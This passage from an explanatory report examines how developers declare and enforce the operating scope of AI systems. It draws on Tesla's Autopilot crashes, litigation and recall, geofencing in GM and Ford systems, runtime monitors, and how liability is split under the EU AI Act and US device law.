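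Unravelling may also fail for declared scopes because leaving out a use can benefit the developer. In the rain example, a company that says nothing loses money. Under the AI Act, a provider that validly excludes hiring from its chatbot's purpose may lose some customers, but it also avoids the duties that come with high-risk uses. Nobody takes the exclusion as an admission that the chatbot ranks applicants badly. Even a company with a good product may therefore omit a use when doing so saves more than it costs.

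### Documented cases and conjecture

Tesla is the best-documented example of a developer describing one product differently to different audiences. In a November 2020 letter, it told the California DMV that a test version of its Full Self-Driving software couldn't recognise or respond to road debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones or bad weather, among other things. Meanwhile, it was selling customers a product called "Full Self-Driving Capability". Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021) quotes the letter.

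The narrower description also affected what Tesla had to report. California requires companies testing autonomous cars to count disengagements, occasions when a car stops driving itself because of a failure or a safety concern. According to The Deep Dive, Tesla reported none for 2020, saying it hadn't tested any vehicles in autonomous mode on the state's public roads. The Los Angeles Times article *Tesla engineer told California DMV that Elon Musk overstated self-driving capability* (2021) called this sort of conduct "word games and rule-skirting".

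In December 2025 the California DMV adopted a judge's conclusion that Tesla had broken state law by using the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misleadingly in its marketing, but it gave the company a chance to correct the problem before any penalty (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The decision doesn't establish that Tesla wrote the narrow description to avoid needing a permit. Level 2 may have been an accurate label, since a system that can't respond to an ambulance needs a supervising driver.

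Other industries offer clearer examples of companies exploiting legal categories. Yew and colleagues report that Chrysler designed a 2001 model to count as a light truck, which faced less demanding environmental rules than a passenger car. They also describe Microsoft arguing that a school controlled its students' data and was therefore responsible for telling them how it was used. A provider might make a similar argument about its customer under the AI Act.

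For the AI Act itself, the case is still largely conjecture. Yew and colleagues suggest that a company could market an educational product as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in schools, since education is on the Act's high-risk list. They note that companies already promote general models for education, but a company that simply wanted to sell its general model to schools would do the same. They also acknowledge that little documentation exists of companies avoiding the Act in these ways. The high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so companies have had little to avoid.

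Makers of parking systems have an incentive to exclude ramps, but that isn't evidence that any of them has done so. Better evidence would be an internal email that discusses dropping a use to avoid a test, or usage records showing that a company knew most of its customers were using the product outside its declared purpose.

### A narrow scope can be sound engineering

Honest developers also start with narrow scopes. A company with evidence from only one camera should limit its declared scope to that camera, and a robotaxi company that has tested only in a dry city should exclude snow. Starting in easy conditions limits the harm from early mistakes and produces data the company can use to widen the scope later. A careful engineer would also exclude the hard conditions in the 140-harms example.

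A certifier can't tell from the wording of a scope alone why the developer chose it, but can learn more from what the developer does about the boundary. A careful engineer would prevent the product from working in hard conditions, as Mercedes and BMW did with high speeds, and would have test results to justify the boundary. A developer that advertises the product for hard conditions, or earns much of its revenue from them, has a weaker claim to be acting out of caution.

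Some honest companies will fail these tests. A small software company may have no technical way to stop customers from misusing its product, and the scope of a genuine first version may be somewhat arbitrary because nobody has enough data to draw a better boundary. A certifier should treat a failed test as a reason to ask for more evidence.

### Reading the scope from everything the developer publishes

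One remedy, proposed in the EU's draft guidelines, is to infer the scope from advertisements, demonstrations and sales calls as well as from the formal declaration. This works well against a company that describes the scope narrowly to regulators and broadly to customers. In the 140-harms example, a developer that advertised the product for hard conditions would have to include those conditions in its certified rate, which would return to 1.4.

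It works less well when customers find the hard uses on their own. A company with a popular general product can say nothing about those uses and rely on online tutorials to promote them. Enforcement can also be slow. The DMV's decision on Tesla came about five years after the company's letter listing what its software couldn't do, and covered only the marketing.

### Reading ambiguity against the developer

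Courts often interpret an ambiguous insurance policy against the insurer that wrote it. Regulators could likewise interpret an ambiguous declared scope against the developer, reading it broadly when deciding what the developer must test and narrowly when deciding where a robot may operate.

Under this rule, a scope of "light to moderate fog" would require Nuro to test its robots in the thickest fog that anyone could reasonably call moderate, but allow it to operate them only in fog that nobody could reasonably call heavy. Nuro could avoid this by giving a figure instead. The rule would make regulators as sceptical as the buyers in Grossman's argument, and developers would no longer benefit from vague wording.

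The rule suits driving systems better than language models. Engineers know how to measure fog, but nobody has a comparable scale for ambiguity in hospital notes, so the rule could penalise developers for imprecision they can't avoid. It also doesn't address a scope that is clear but too narrow.

### Setting a minimum scope

A regulator could instead require every product of a given type to handle certain conditions. This would stop developers from excluding those conditions from the scope when their products do badly in them. In the example, the developer would have to bring the rate in hard conditions down to 3 per million to meet the limit, or leave the market.

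Stricter rules could drive developers out of a market. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) describes "regulatory flight", in which organisations choose not to develop technologies in regions with such rules. A minimum scope could also prohibit good narrow products. Mercedes could not have sold Drive Pilot if every Level 3 car had been required to drive itself at night and in rain. IDx-DR would have reached patients later if every retinal program had been required to work with several cameras.

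The case for a minimum scope is strongest when the user can't avoid a condition. A robotaxi may meet an ambulance on any street, so a company shouldn't be able to exclude ambulances. It can exclude a mountain road by not sending cars there. Sudden rain is somewhere in between, and a sensible minimum might require only that the car can stop safely when the rain starts.

### Publishing the exact declaration

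Publishing a declaration takes little effort and lets outsiders find contradictions. Because Waymo's California declaration is public, anyone can see that it didn't mention construction zones. Once Tesla's letters became public, journalists could compare them with its advertising. Competitors can already see where a robotaxi drives and when it stops for rain, which weakens the objection companies may raise that publication would reveal their limits.

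Publication helps less if readers don't notice omissions, and the disclosure experiments suggest they often don't. An authority could reduce this problem by publishing a standard list of conditions and requiring the developer to mark each one as included, excluded or untested. A hospital buyer is more likely to notice "children: untested" than to notice that children aren't mentioned. Customers could see from the list which 20 million uses the certificate doesn't cover, although publishing it wouldn't directly prevent any of the 140 harms.

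### Testing foreseeable misuse

The most direct remedy is to require the developer to test the uses people will predictably attempt, including those outside the declared scope. In the 140-harms example, such tests would reveal the rate of 5 per million in hard conditions. The developer could no longer avoid the cost of these tests by declaring a narrow scope, and the certifier could ask the developer to block those uses or make them safer before the product is approved.

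Deciding which uses count as foreseeable is difficult. The developer of a bleeding detector for adults can easily foresee that hospitals will use it on children. But the developer of a general chatbot can foresee thousands of uses, and testing them all properly would cost far more than most products earn. The certifier could start with uses that are common and dangerous, using complaints and usage records from earlier versions to identify them.

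The developer shouldn't make that selection alone, since it would have the same reasons to leave out awkward uses as it had when writing the scope. Yew and colleagues suggest that the EU consider requiring independent third parties to carry out risk assessments. An independent assessor would still depend on the developer for usage records, and would have less reason to press for them if the developer were paying for the assessment.

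## Keeping a running system inside its declared scope

Testing foreseeable misuse can show how much harm a product would do outside its declared scope, but the developer still has to keep people from using it there. The developer can do this by instructing users, supervising them, or building a technical restriction into the product.

| | Driving system | Medical device | General model |
|---|---|---|---|
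| Instruction | The manual limits the system to motorways | The label limits the program to adults | The usage policy excludes hiring |
| Supervision | A camera checks that the driver is watching the road | The hospital reviews which patients staff have scanned | The provider reviews accounts with suspicious use |
| Restriction | The system won't switch on elsewhere | The program rejects a child's scan | The model can't open applicants' files |

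An instruction takes almost no effort to give, but it works only if users know about it and choose to follow it. Supervision can catch users who don't, though usually after they have started. A restriction doesn't need the user's cooperation, but the product must be able to detect the condition it should avoid. A car can easily detect which road it is on, but it is hard for a chatbot to determine whether a list of names is for a wedding or a job interview.

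### Autopilot and the Williston crash

In May 2016, a Tesla running on Autopilot, a Level 2 system, hit a lorry crossing the road near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but cannot regulate carmakers, found in its 2017 report that Tesla had not designed Autopilot to detect crossing traffic. Tesla advised drivers to use Autopilot only on limited-access roads, which traffic joins and leaves by ramps, but the driver had used it on two roads that were not limited-access.

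Tesla restricted Autopilot by speed, seat-belt use and the presence of a vehicle ahead, but not by type of road, even though the car could already identify the road from GPS, map data and its camera. The system for monitoring the driver's attention was also weak. It relied on the force on the steering wheel, and it detected his hands for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes he spent on Autopilot. After the crash, Tesla made the timing of its hands-off warnings depend on the road, but drivers could still switch on Autopilot wherever the lane markings were good enough.

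In September 2017 the NTSB recommended that six carmakers, including Tesla, add safeguards that limit Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for. It also asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that carmakers had done so.

### Super Cruise and its map

General Motors (GM) launched its own Level 2 system, Super Cruise, in the same year, with a geofence that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel only on roads GM has approved. GM's *Everything you need to know about Super Cruise today* (2026) explains that survey vehicles scan the roads with lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and that GM sends the resulting maps to its customers' cars. Each car matches the map against what its sensors detect to identify its road and lane.

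The restriction limits where customers can use the system, so GM has had to keep extending the map. Super Cruise began on interstates and by early 2024 covered up to 750,000 miles of road in the United States and Canada, according to Axios' *GM adds hands-free driving on rural roads* (2024). The United States alone has about four million miles of public road. A Tesla driver could use Autopilot on many roads that GM had not yet mapped, including some where it would have worked well.

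Tesla argued that limits of this kind don't apply to Level 2 systems because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021) quotes this reply and objects that SAE's own standard treats a Level 2 system's operational design domain (ODD) as limited. Tesla had a point, since a driver can see that an unmapped country road is empty and well marked, but the driver also has to know what the system can't detect. The Williston driver either didn't know this or didn't act on it, and a car that could identify the road was well placed to stop him from using the system there.

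### What became of the recommendation

KQED reported in 2017 that Tesla first responded by saying Autopilot improved safety overall. NHTSA declined the request made to it, writing in a February 2018 letter that it had no plans to develop a verification method and would act if it found a defect. In March 2019, another Tesla driver died in Delray Beach, Florida, in a crash the NTSB considered very similar to the first. The NTSB named NHTSA's failure to develop that method as a contributing cause.

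By February 2021, the NTSB had rated the other five carmakers' responses as acceptable and Tesla's as unacceptable. That October, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy wrote to Elon Musk that Tesla had not responded to the recommendations (Krisher, 2021, *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate*). She apparently didn't count Tesla's earlier argument as a response.

The recommendation was still open in April 2026, after a recall of Autopilot and the Benavides verdict against Tesla. NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* now gives the six carmakers a single rating, "Acceptable Action", with no separate entry for Tesla. The request to NHTSA is also open. Nearly nine years on, American carmakers can still choose whether to enforce a system's declared scope with a geofence or only state it in the manual.

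### Two fatal crashes inside a geofence

Ford's BlueCruise allows hands-free driving only on certain mapped motorways. In early 2024, two Ford drivers using this mode hit stationary cars at more than 70 mph in separate crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) praises Ford's geofence because it doesn't rely on drivers to obey a restriction. But both crashes happened on roads where Ford allowed hands-free driving.

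The geofence restricted where hands-free mode worked but didn't account for speed, which mattered more. Ford designed its cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles above 65 mph, because at long range the sensors might mistake a sign or a bridge for a car and make the vehicle brake unnecessarily. Yet hands-free mode worked at up to 80 mph. Between those speeds, only the driver and a separate emergency braking system could prevent a collision with a stopped car, and Ford told investigators it wouldn't expect that braking system to react in conditions like these. The owner's manual didn't mention the 65 mph limit.

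Ford also supervised its drivers better than Tesla had in 2016, with a camera that tracked their eyes. The system warned a driver who looked away from the road for more than five seconds, but a glance back of 0.2 seconds restarted the count. The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash. Under the test rules of Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, a system must warn drivers whose short glances away add up to ten seconds in thirty, so a system that met those rules would probably have warned him. The Philadelphia driver was probably holding a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators recreated this, the camera recorded a driver who was looking at the phone as looking at the road.

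Ford's mode that requires hands on the wheel has no geofence and works at up to 113 mph. The driver's duties are stricter in this mode, but the system can run on roads that are harder for it.

### Noticing the boundary in time

A Level 3 or Level 4 car has to recognise that it is about to leave its ODD early enough to respond. Some boundaries are easy to anticipate. The car can check its route against the edge of the mapped area before the trip starts, and the operator can follow a storm on weather radar. The car can detect other boundaries, such as a fog bank or an unannounced lane closure, only with its sensors during the trip.

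According to *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), a developer of automated trucks would have to show that the truck measures each condition correctly, recognises when a measurement is outside the permitted range, and then carries out a safe stop. If the truck's sensors record heavy snow as light snow, it will drive on even though the rest of the software works. The paper therefore suggests that developers track how often trucks in service fail to detect snowfall.

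The car can reduce what it does as it approaches the limit. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes research on systems that do this. The robotaxis limited to 2.5 mm/h of rain might slow down at 1.5 mm/h and stop accepting passengers at 2 mm/h. If the rain gets heavier by 0.1 mm/h every minute, each car has ten minutes to finish its trip after it slows down, but in a cloudburst it may have only a few seconds.

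At Level 3, the car first asks the driver to take over. UN Regulation 157 normally gives the driver at least ten seconds before the car begins to stop by itself. In that time a car travels about 170 metres at 60 km/h and 360 metres at 130 km/h. If the car can recognise roadworks from only 200 metres away, it can hand over in time at the lower speed, but at the higher speed it has to start braking before the ten seconds are over. A Level 4 car must be able to reach a safe stop from anywhere in its ODD.

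### When stopping creates the danger

The safety of a stop depends on where the car makes it. The three people who died in the Ford crashes were all in cars stopped in a traffic lane, which is where a robotaxi ends up if it stops at once instead of finding a hard shoulder. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* cites a 2024 study that found that when and how a car stops after a fault both affect safety.

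For example, heavy rain flooded some streets in San Francisco on 18 November 2026. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before it suspended service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). The suspension came too late for several cars, which couldn't get through the water and caused traffic jams, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. One car blocked a flooded junction.

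Waymo's declared scope in California covers all rain, so the company was applying a stricter limit than it had declared. A certifier who read only the declaration wouldn't have known. The following Monday, Waymo paused rides before the next storm arrived (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). The pause made the streets safer, but people who would have taken a robotaxi in Thanksgiving week had to travel some other way, including on any days when the forecast was wrong.

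### Checking what goes into a medical program

A company that sells diagnostic software can't supervise the clinics that use it, but the software can check each image before analysing it. IDx-DR, the retinal program, checks image quality. Software can also check the information stored with an image, which in hospital scan files usually includes the patient's age and the scanner model. The bleeding detector for adults could therefore reject a scan marked as a child's or one from a scanner the company hadn't tested.

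Checks like these are easy to add and would prevent the most obvious off-label use, but they fail when the record is wrong or empty. Hospitals often register an unconscious patient with no papers under a made-up date of birth, which can produce an age such as 126. The developer has to decide in advance how the program should handle such an age. If the program rejects the scan, a patient who may well have a head injury goes without its help. A better design might analyse the scan and mark the age as unconfirmed for the radiologist.

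Software can't check other limits from the file alone. The current indications for the retinal program exclude people with visual symptoms, but a photograph of the retina doesn't show whether the patient has blurred vision. The program could require staff to answer a question about symptoms before it accepts the photographs, but it couldn't check the answer. The clinic still has to rely on instructions for such conditions.

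Rejecting images also carries a medical risk. In the IDx-DR trial, ten of the 33 people whose photographs the program rejected had the disease (30%), compared with 24% of those it assessed. The trial had too few rejections to show that rejected patients are more likely to have the disease, but it does show that a clinic can't assume that a patient with no result is healthy. With the new quality check in version 2.3, about 117 more people in a clinic network that screens 10,000 would need new photographs or a referral.

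### Restricting a general model

Developers of general models can restrict who uses the model, what it can do and what people ask of it. Anthropic, for example, restricts who can use Fable and Mythos through separate access rules for each. An access tier works best when membership of a group is a good predictor of how someone will use the model, and less well when one organisation does many kinds of work.

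Tool permissions determine which files the model can read and which actions it can take. The hospital that uses a model for discharge letters could let it read the notes of adults on general wards and write a draft, but not send the draft or change a patient's list of medicines. Of the controls on a running system, permissions come closest to a geofence, because ordinary software outside the model enforces the limit, and a tester can check it by trying each forbidden action. Permissions don't stop the model from writing the wrong medicine in the draft, or a doctor from pasting in a newborn's notes.

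A usage classifier is a program, often a smaller AI model, that estimates whether a request or an answer belongs to an excluded use. The provider can then block it, warn the user or pass it to a human reviewer. Classifiers are better at recognising topics than purposes. A request to rank five people by experience could come from a recruiter or from someone choosing speakers for a conference. An account that uploads 200 CVs every week is easier to interpret. But the provider has to look across a customer's conversations to notice the pattern, which many hospitals and law firms would refuse to allow.

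### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

All these checks cover only conditions that someone anticipated. A runtime monitor can also screen for inputs unlike anything the developer prepared for.

The simplest monitors still start from a list of operating conditions. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, built one for a car that parks itself. It feeds measurements such as light, rain, fog and speed into a network of linked probabilities, which estimates how far to trust the car's object detector at that moment. They also used simulated drives to learn more exact limits. One learned rule puts speeds above 43.79 km/h outside the operational design domain (ODD). Another, for the same light and sun, puts speeds above 56.64 km/h back inside it if the rain isn't too heavy. An engineer should check such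 limits, because there is no obvious physical reason why a car would be safe at 40 km/h, unsafe at 50 and safe again at 60.

Other monitors compare each input with the training data. A neural network converts an image into a list of numbers that represent its features. The monitor stores these lists for the training images, measures how far a new image's list is from the nearest stored ones, and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold. Another method is to train several models separately and raise an alarm when their outputs disagree.

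The developer wants to know whether the model is about to make a mistake, and unfamiliar input is only a rough guide to that. A model may read an unusual image correctly and misread an ordinary one, as the runway detector did inside its landing cone. Dario and colleagues note that the limits engineers write for a whole system don't always match the limits relevant to the model inside it. They add that engineers mostly turn to machine learning when they can't specify the operating conditions well. The monitor's designers then have to work from the same incomplete specification.

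A monitor that is itself a neural network needs its own evidence of safety. Christensen and colleagues left such monitors out of their work on deriving an ODD from data because each one would add a second training problem and need its own ODD. Their simpler mathematical method avoids these problems, but a monitor based on it would be very cautious, since the method rejected many conditions inside the true ODD that the flight records didn't cover.

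Estimating how many unfamiliar inputs a monitor will catch is even harder. A developer can measure this only with examples it has collected, such as images of fog, snow and smoke, and these can't include conditions that nobody thought of. A monitor that detects 95% of those images might detect a much smaller share of images taken through a cracked lens.

### How many alarms are right

Suppose that figure of 95% does hold, that 5% of inputs are outside the scope, and that the monitor raises a false alarm for 2% of the inputs inside it. Out of 10,000 inputs:

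| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the scope | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Inside the scope | 190 | 9,310 | 9,500 |
| Total | 665 | 9,335 | 10,000 |

The monitor misses 25 inputs, or 0.25% of the total, and stops 190 (1.9%) needlessly. The share of its alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{475}{475+190}\approx 71\%$$

In the field-risk formula, the monitor reduces q from 5% to about 0.27%, because only 25 of the 9,335 inputs that still reach the system are outside the scope. The resulting risk estimate assumes that these 25 inputs are no more dangerous than the ones the monitor caught, which may be wrong if the monitor missed them because they look normal.

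The same monitor's alarms are much less reliable when use outside the scope is rare. If only 50 of 10,000 inputs (0.5%) are outside the scope, the monitor catches about 48 of them but also raises 199 false alarms, so only 19% of its alarms are correct. If a developer's instructions and restrictions make out-of-scope use this rare, most alarms will be false, and staff may start to ignore them.

A camera makes the problem worse because it produces so many inputs. At ten images a second, a false-alarm rate of 2% means 12 false alarms a minute. The developer could make the car react only to three alarms in a row. If the errors were independent, false alarms would then come about once every three and a half hours:

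$$600\times0.02^3=0.0048\ \text{per minute}$$

But errors in successive images are rarely independent, since the low sun that causes a monitor error in one image will still be there in the next. Waiting for the third image also takes 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 130 km/h travels about seven metres.

The right threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. If the bleeding detector rejects a scan, a radiologist reads it unaided, as radiologists did before the hospital bought the program, so the developer can use a sensitive monitor. But a robotaxi that stops on a fast road because of a false alarm may cause the kind of crash the monitor was meant to prevent. Ford faced the same choice when it decided that its cruise control should ignore stationary vehicles when the car is traveling above 65 mph. This avoided a great deal of needless braking but relied on drivers to see vehicles that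 really had stopped.

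## Who answers for use outside the declared scope

No monitor or restriction will keep every user inside the declared scope. When a user goes outside it and causes harm, a court or regulator has to decide how to divide the blame between the user and the developer that made this possible. A Miami jury did this in 2025 in the case of a woman killed by a Tesla on Autopilot, on a road that Autopilot wasn't meant for.

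### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida. It is a mostly unlit two-lane road with several bends, and people often stop beside it. McGee had switched on Autopilot, which limited the car to 45 mph because the road wasn't a highway. He pressed the accelerator and raised the speed to 62 mph. Autopilot kept steering, while the dashboard showed a message that the cruise control wouldn't brake.

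McGee then dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car detected a stop sign, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it sounded no warning and didn't apply its emergency brakes. It ran the stop sign and pushed the Tahoe into the two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

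In the owner's manual, Tesla described Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, as "intended for use only on highways and limited-access roads", but the company let drivers activate it on roads like this one. The car could evidently detect which kind of road it was on, since it applied the 45 mph limit only off the highway.

Tesla also had a record of how McGee used the system. In three months he had accumulated 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot shut off because he had ignored its warnings. A strikeout was supposed to disable Autopilot for the rest of the drive, but McGee often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using it. On the day of the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another.

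Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla. Florida courts use two tests for a defective design: whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks. Both tests cover foreseeable use as well as intended use, so Tesla couldn't win just by citing the manual. The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had a geofence, a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and automatic braking for obstacles outside its lane. They pointed out that General Motors was already selling Super Cruise with a geofence.

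Tesla replied that the driver of a Level 2 car decides when and where to use its features, and that no manufacturer has to make a product impossible to misuse. Its argument about causation was better. The plaintiffs' own experts conceded that a geofence wouldn't have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have reached for his phone in any car. Other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot. The plaintiffs answered that McGee took his eyes off the road because he expected the car to protect him. He testified, "I trusted the technology too much" (Condon, 2025, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*). Judge Beth Bloom left causation to the jury because, under Florida law, a defect can be a legal cause of an injury without being the only cause or even the main one.

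In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed $42.6 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, and Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer.

The result depended partly on who died. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes had killed the Tesla's driver. In most states, a driver who bears 67% of the fault collects nothing. A carmaker can therefore owe large damages for a missing geofence if a bystander dies, but nothing if the driver dies in an otherwise identical crash.

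### Tesla's appeal

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. She found that the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the case as pending there in August.

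The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups support Tesla. In their *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), they argue that the three missing features were not standard in 2019 and that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash. They also say the verdict punishes Tesla for offering driver assistance at all, since nobody claims that a car without it needs a geofence. If so, a cautious manufacturer would leave driver assistance out, and drivers would lose whatever safety it brings.

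That objection has some force against the demand for more automatic braking, because a more sensitive system also brakes for things that aren't there. It is weaker against the geofence, because Tesla's car already recognised the type of road and a competitor had shown that customers would buy a system with this limit. But the plaintiffs criticised several features at once, so it is hard to tell how much the missing geofence contributed to the verdict.

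The punitive damages look more vulnerable. In 2025 a Florida appeals court refused to let another plaintiff seek them from Tesla over the 2019 death of the driver Jeremy Banner at Delray Beach. It reasoned that Autopilot was state of the art and met industry and regulatory standards, and that Tesla had repeatedly warned against misuse. According to WSHB, a law firm that writes from the defence side, Judge Bloom allowed punitive damages in Benavides because a jury could conclude from Tesla's marketing, design choices and warnings that the company had consciously disregarded a known danger.

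Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* describes a brief in which the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia ask the court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, to cap the punitive damages at three times Tesla's share of the compensation. The cap would cut the punitive damages to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million.

Few other juries have considered the question, because Tesla usually settles. In September 2026, for example, it settled a lawsuit over a 2023 crash in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire engine on a California motorway, killing the driver, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). The terms are confidential.

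### The Autopilot recall

A jury decides about one crash, usually years later, but NHTSA can act on a whole fleet because American law requires a manufacturer to recall vehicles with a defect that poses an unreasonable safety risk. By June 2022 the agency had found that drivers were using Autopilot where its capabilities were limited, as Fortune (2022) reported, and had moved its investigation into the final stage.

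NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes. It set aside 489 because the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, the data were too thin or the crash was unrelated. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the other 467 into three types:

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The car hit something that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard | 211 |
| The car left the road where grip was poor, for instance on a wet surface | 145 |
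| The driver switched off the steering by accident and the car left the road | 111 |

The poor-grip crashes are the clearest cases of use outside the declared scope, since Tesla advised against using Autopilot in those conditions. The 211 collisions were the deadliest group, with 14 deaths in 13 crashes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that investigators could determine how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of these collisions. In 59 of those, it had been visible for at least five seconds.

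NHTSA concluded that Tesla's system inspired confidence in drivers but checked only weakly whether they were paying attention, and that this mismatch had led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". Misuse by drivers was therefore no defence for Tesla, because the defect was that the car did too little to prevent it.

Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles on 12 December 2023 and fixed them with a software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the changes. Drivers could still switch on Autopilot away from highways, because Tesla did not add a geofence, but the software checked their attention more strictly as they approached traffic lights and stop signs. The update also introduced a one-week suspension for drivers with three or five strikeouts, depending on whether the car could use its cabin camera. McGee had 23 strikeouts, enough for several suspensions, and one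 of the plaintiffs' experts thought the suspension would probably have prevented his crash.

By January 2026 Tesla had updated 98.8% of the vehicles, according to figures in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is a very high rate for a recall, but it doesn't show that the update worked. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it did, after finding 20 crashes of the same three types in updated cars. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists use "in environments the system is not designed for" among the problems to examine. When testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. One of the changes was also optional on cars already sold, and a driver could turn it off while driving.

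The 20 crashes in the four and a half months after the recall are hard to interpret on their own, because the count was preliminary and many cars had the update for only part of that time. They average between four and five a month, which looks like a large improvement on the year or so to August 2023, for which NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of these types, or about 17 a month. NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly mileage driven on Autopilot with and without the update, which would allow a proper comparison.

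### The driver

The driver of a Level 2 car is legally responsible for driving it, regardless of what the manufacturer should have done. In December 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot left a motorway in Gardena, California, ran a red light and killed two people in another car. Prosecutors charged the driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, with vehicular manslaughter but did not charge Tesla. Aziz Riad pleaded no contest, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years' probation.

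Punishing drivers gives other drivers a reason to stay attentive. But few private drivers could pay a family anything like $129 million, and a conviction doesn't stop the next owner from using the same system on the same road.

### The deployer under the EU AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility between the provider and the deployer in advance. Under Article 26, the deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and ensure that any input data the deployer controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a serious risk, it must suspend that use and tell the provider and the authorities.

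Article 25 goes further and can turn the deployer, or anyone else in the supply chain, into the provider. This happens if the company:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

Suppose the seller of a general chatbot has validly excluded hiring from the chatbot's purpose, and an employer uses it to rank applicants anyway. The employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It must manage the risks, write the technical documentation, carry out a conformity assessment and register the system, although it didn't build the chatbot and may know little about how it works.

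The original provider must normally help by providing information and technical access. But if it clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, it doesn't have to hand over the documentation. The employer would then have little chance of meeting its new duties, so in practice Article 25 comes close to forbidding the use. This gives the chatbot's seller another reason to write the exclusion.

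A deployer that breaks Article 26, or a provider that breaks its own duties, faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. An employer with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €60 million, and one with €20 million up to €600,000. National authorities decide the actual amounts. There are no cases yet, because the duties for hiring systems don't apply until December 2027.

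These fines go to the state, and an applicant whom the chatbot wrongly rejected would have to seek compensation under other laws, such as those on discrimination. For physical injuries, the EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Courts must consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use when deciding whether it was defective, so a European court could face much the same question as the jury in Miami.

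### Doctors and off-label use

American law gives doctors much more freedom than the AI Act gives deployers. Congress has said that the device rules do not limit a practitioner's authority to prescribe or use a legally marketed device for any condition, within a legitimate relationship with the patient. Companies often leave children, pregnant women and people with rare diseases out of trials, so a strict ban on off-label use would deny these patients many treatments their doctors have good reason to try.

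A doctor who uses an AI system outside its declared scope still answers for that choice under malpractice law, which compares it with what a reasonably careful colleague would have done. For example, if a bleeding detector certified for adults missed a bleed in a child's scan, the family would have a much stronger claim if no radiologist had also read the scan.

The device's maker may not promote the same use. Once a company markets a device for an unauthorised purpose, that purpose counts as an intended use, and selling the device for it can be a crime. Acclarent, for example, had clearance for a small implant to keep a sinus open and moisten it with saline. Prosecutors argued that the company had really designed the implant to release a steroid and had sold it for that purpose. In 2016 a jury convicted the chief executive, William Facteau, and the head of sales, Patrick Fabian, of misdemeanours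 but acquitted them of fraud. The judge fined Facteau $1 million and Fabian $500,000.

### The free-speech dispute

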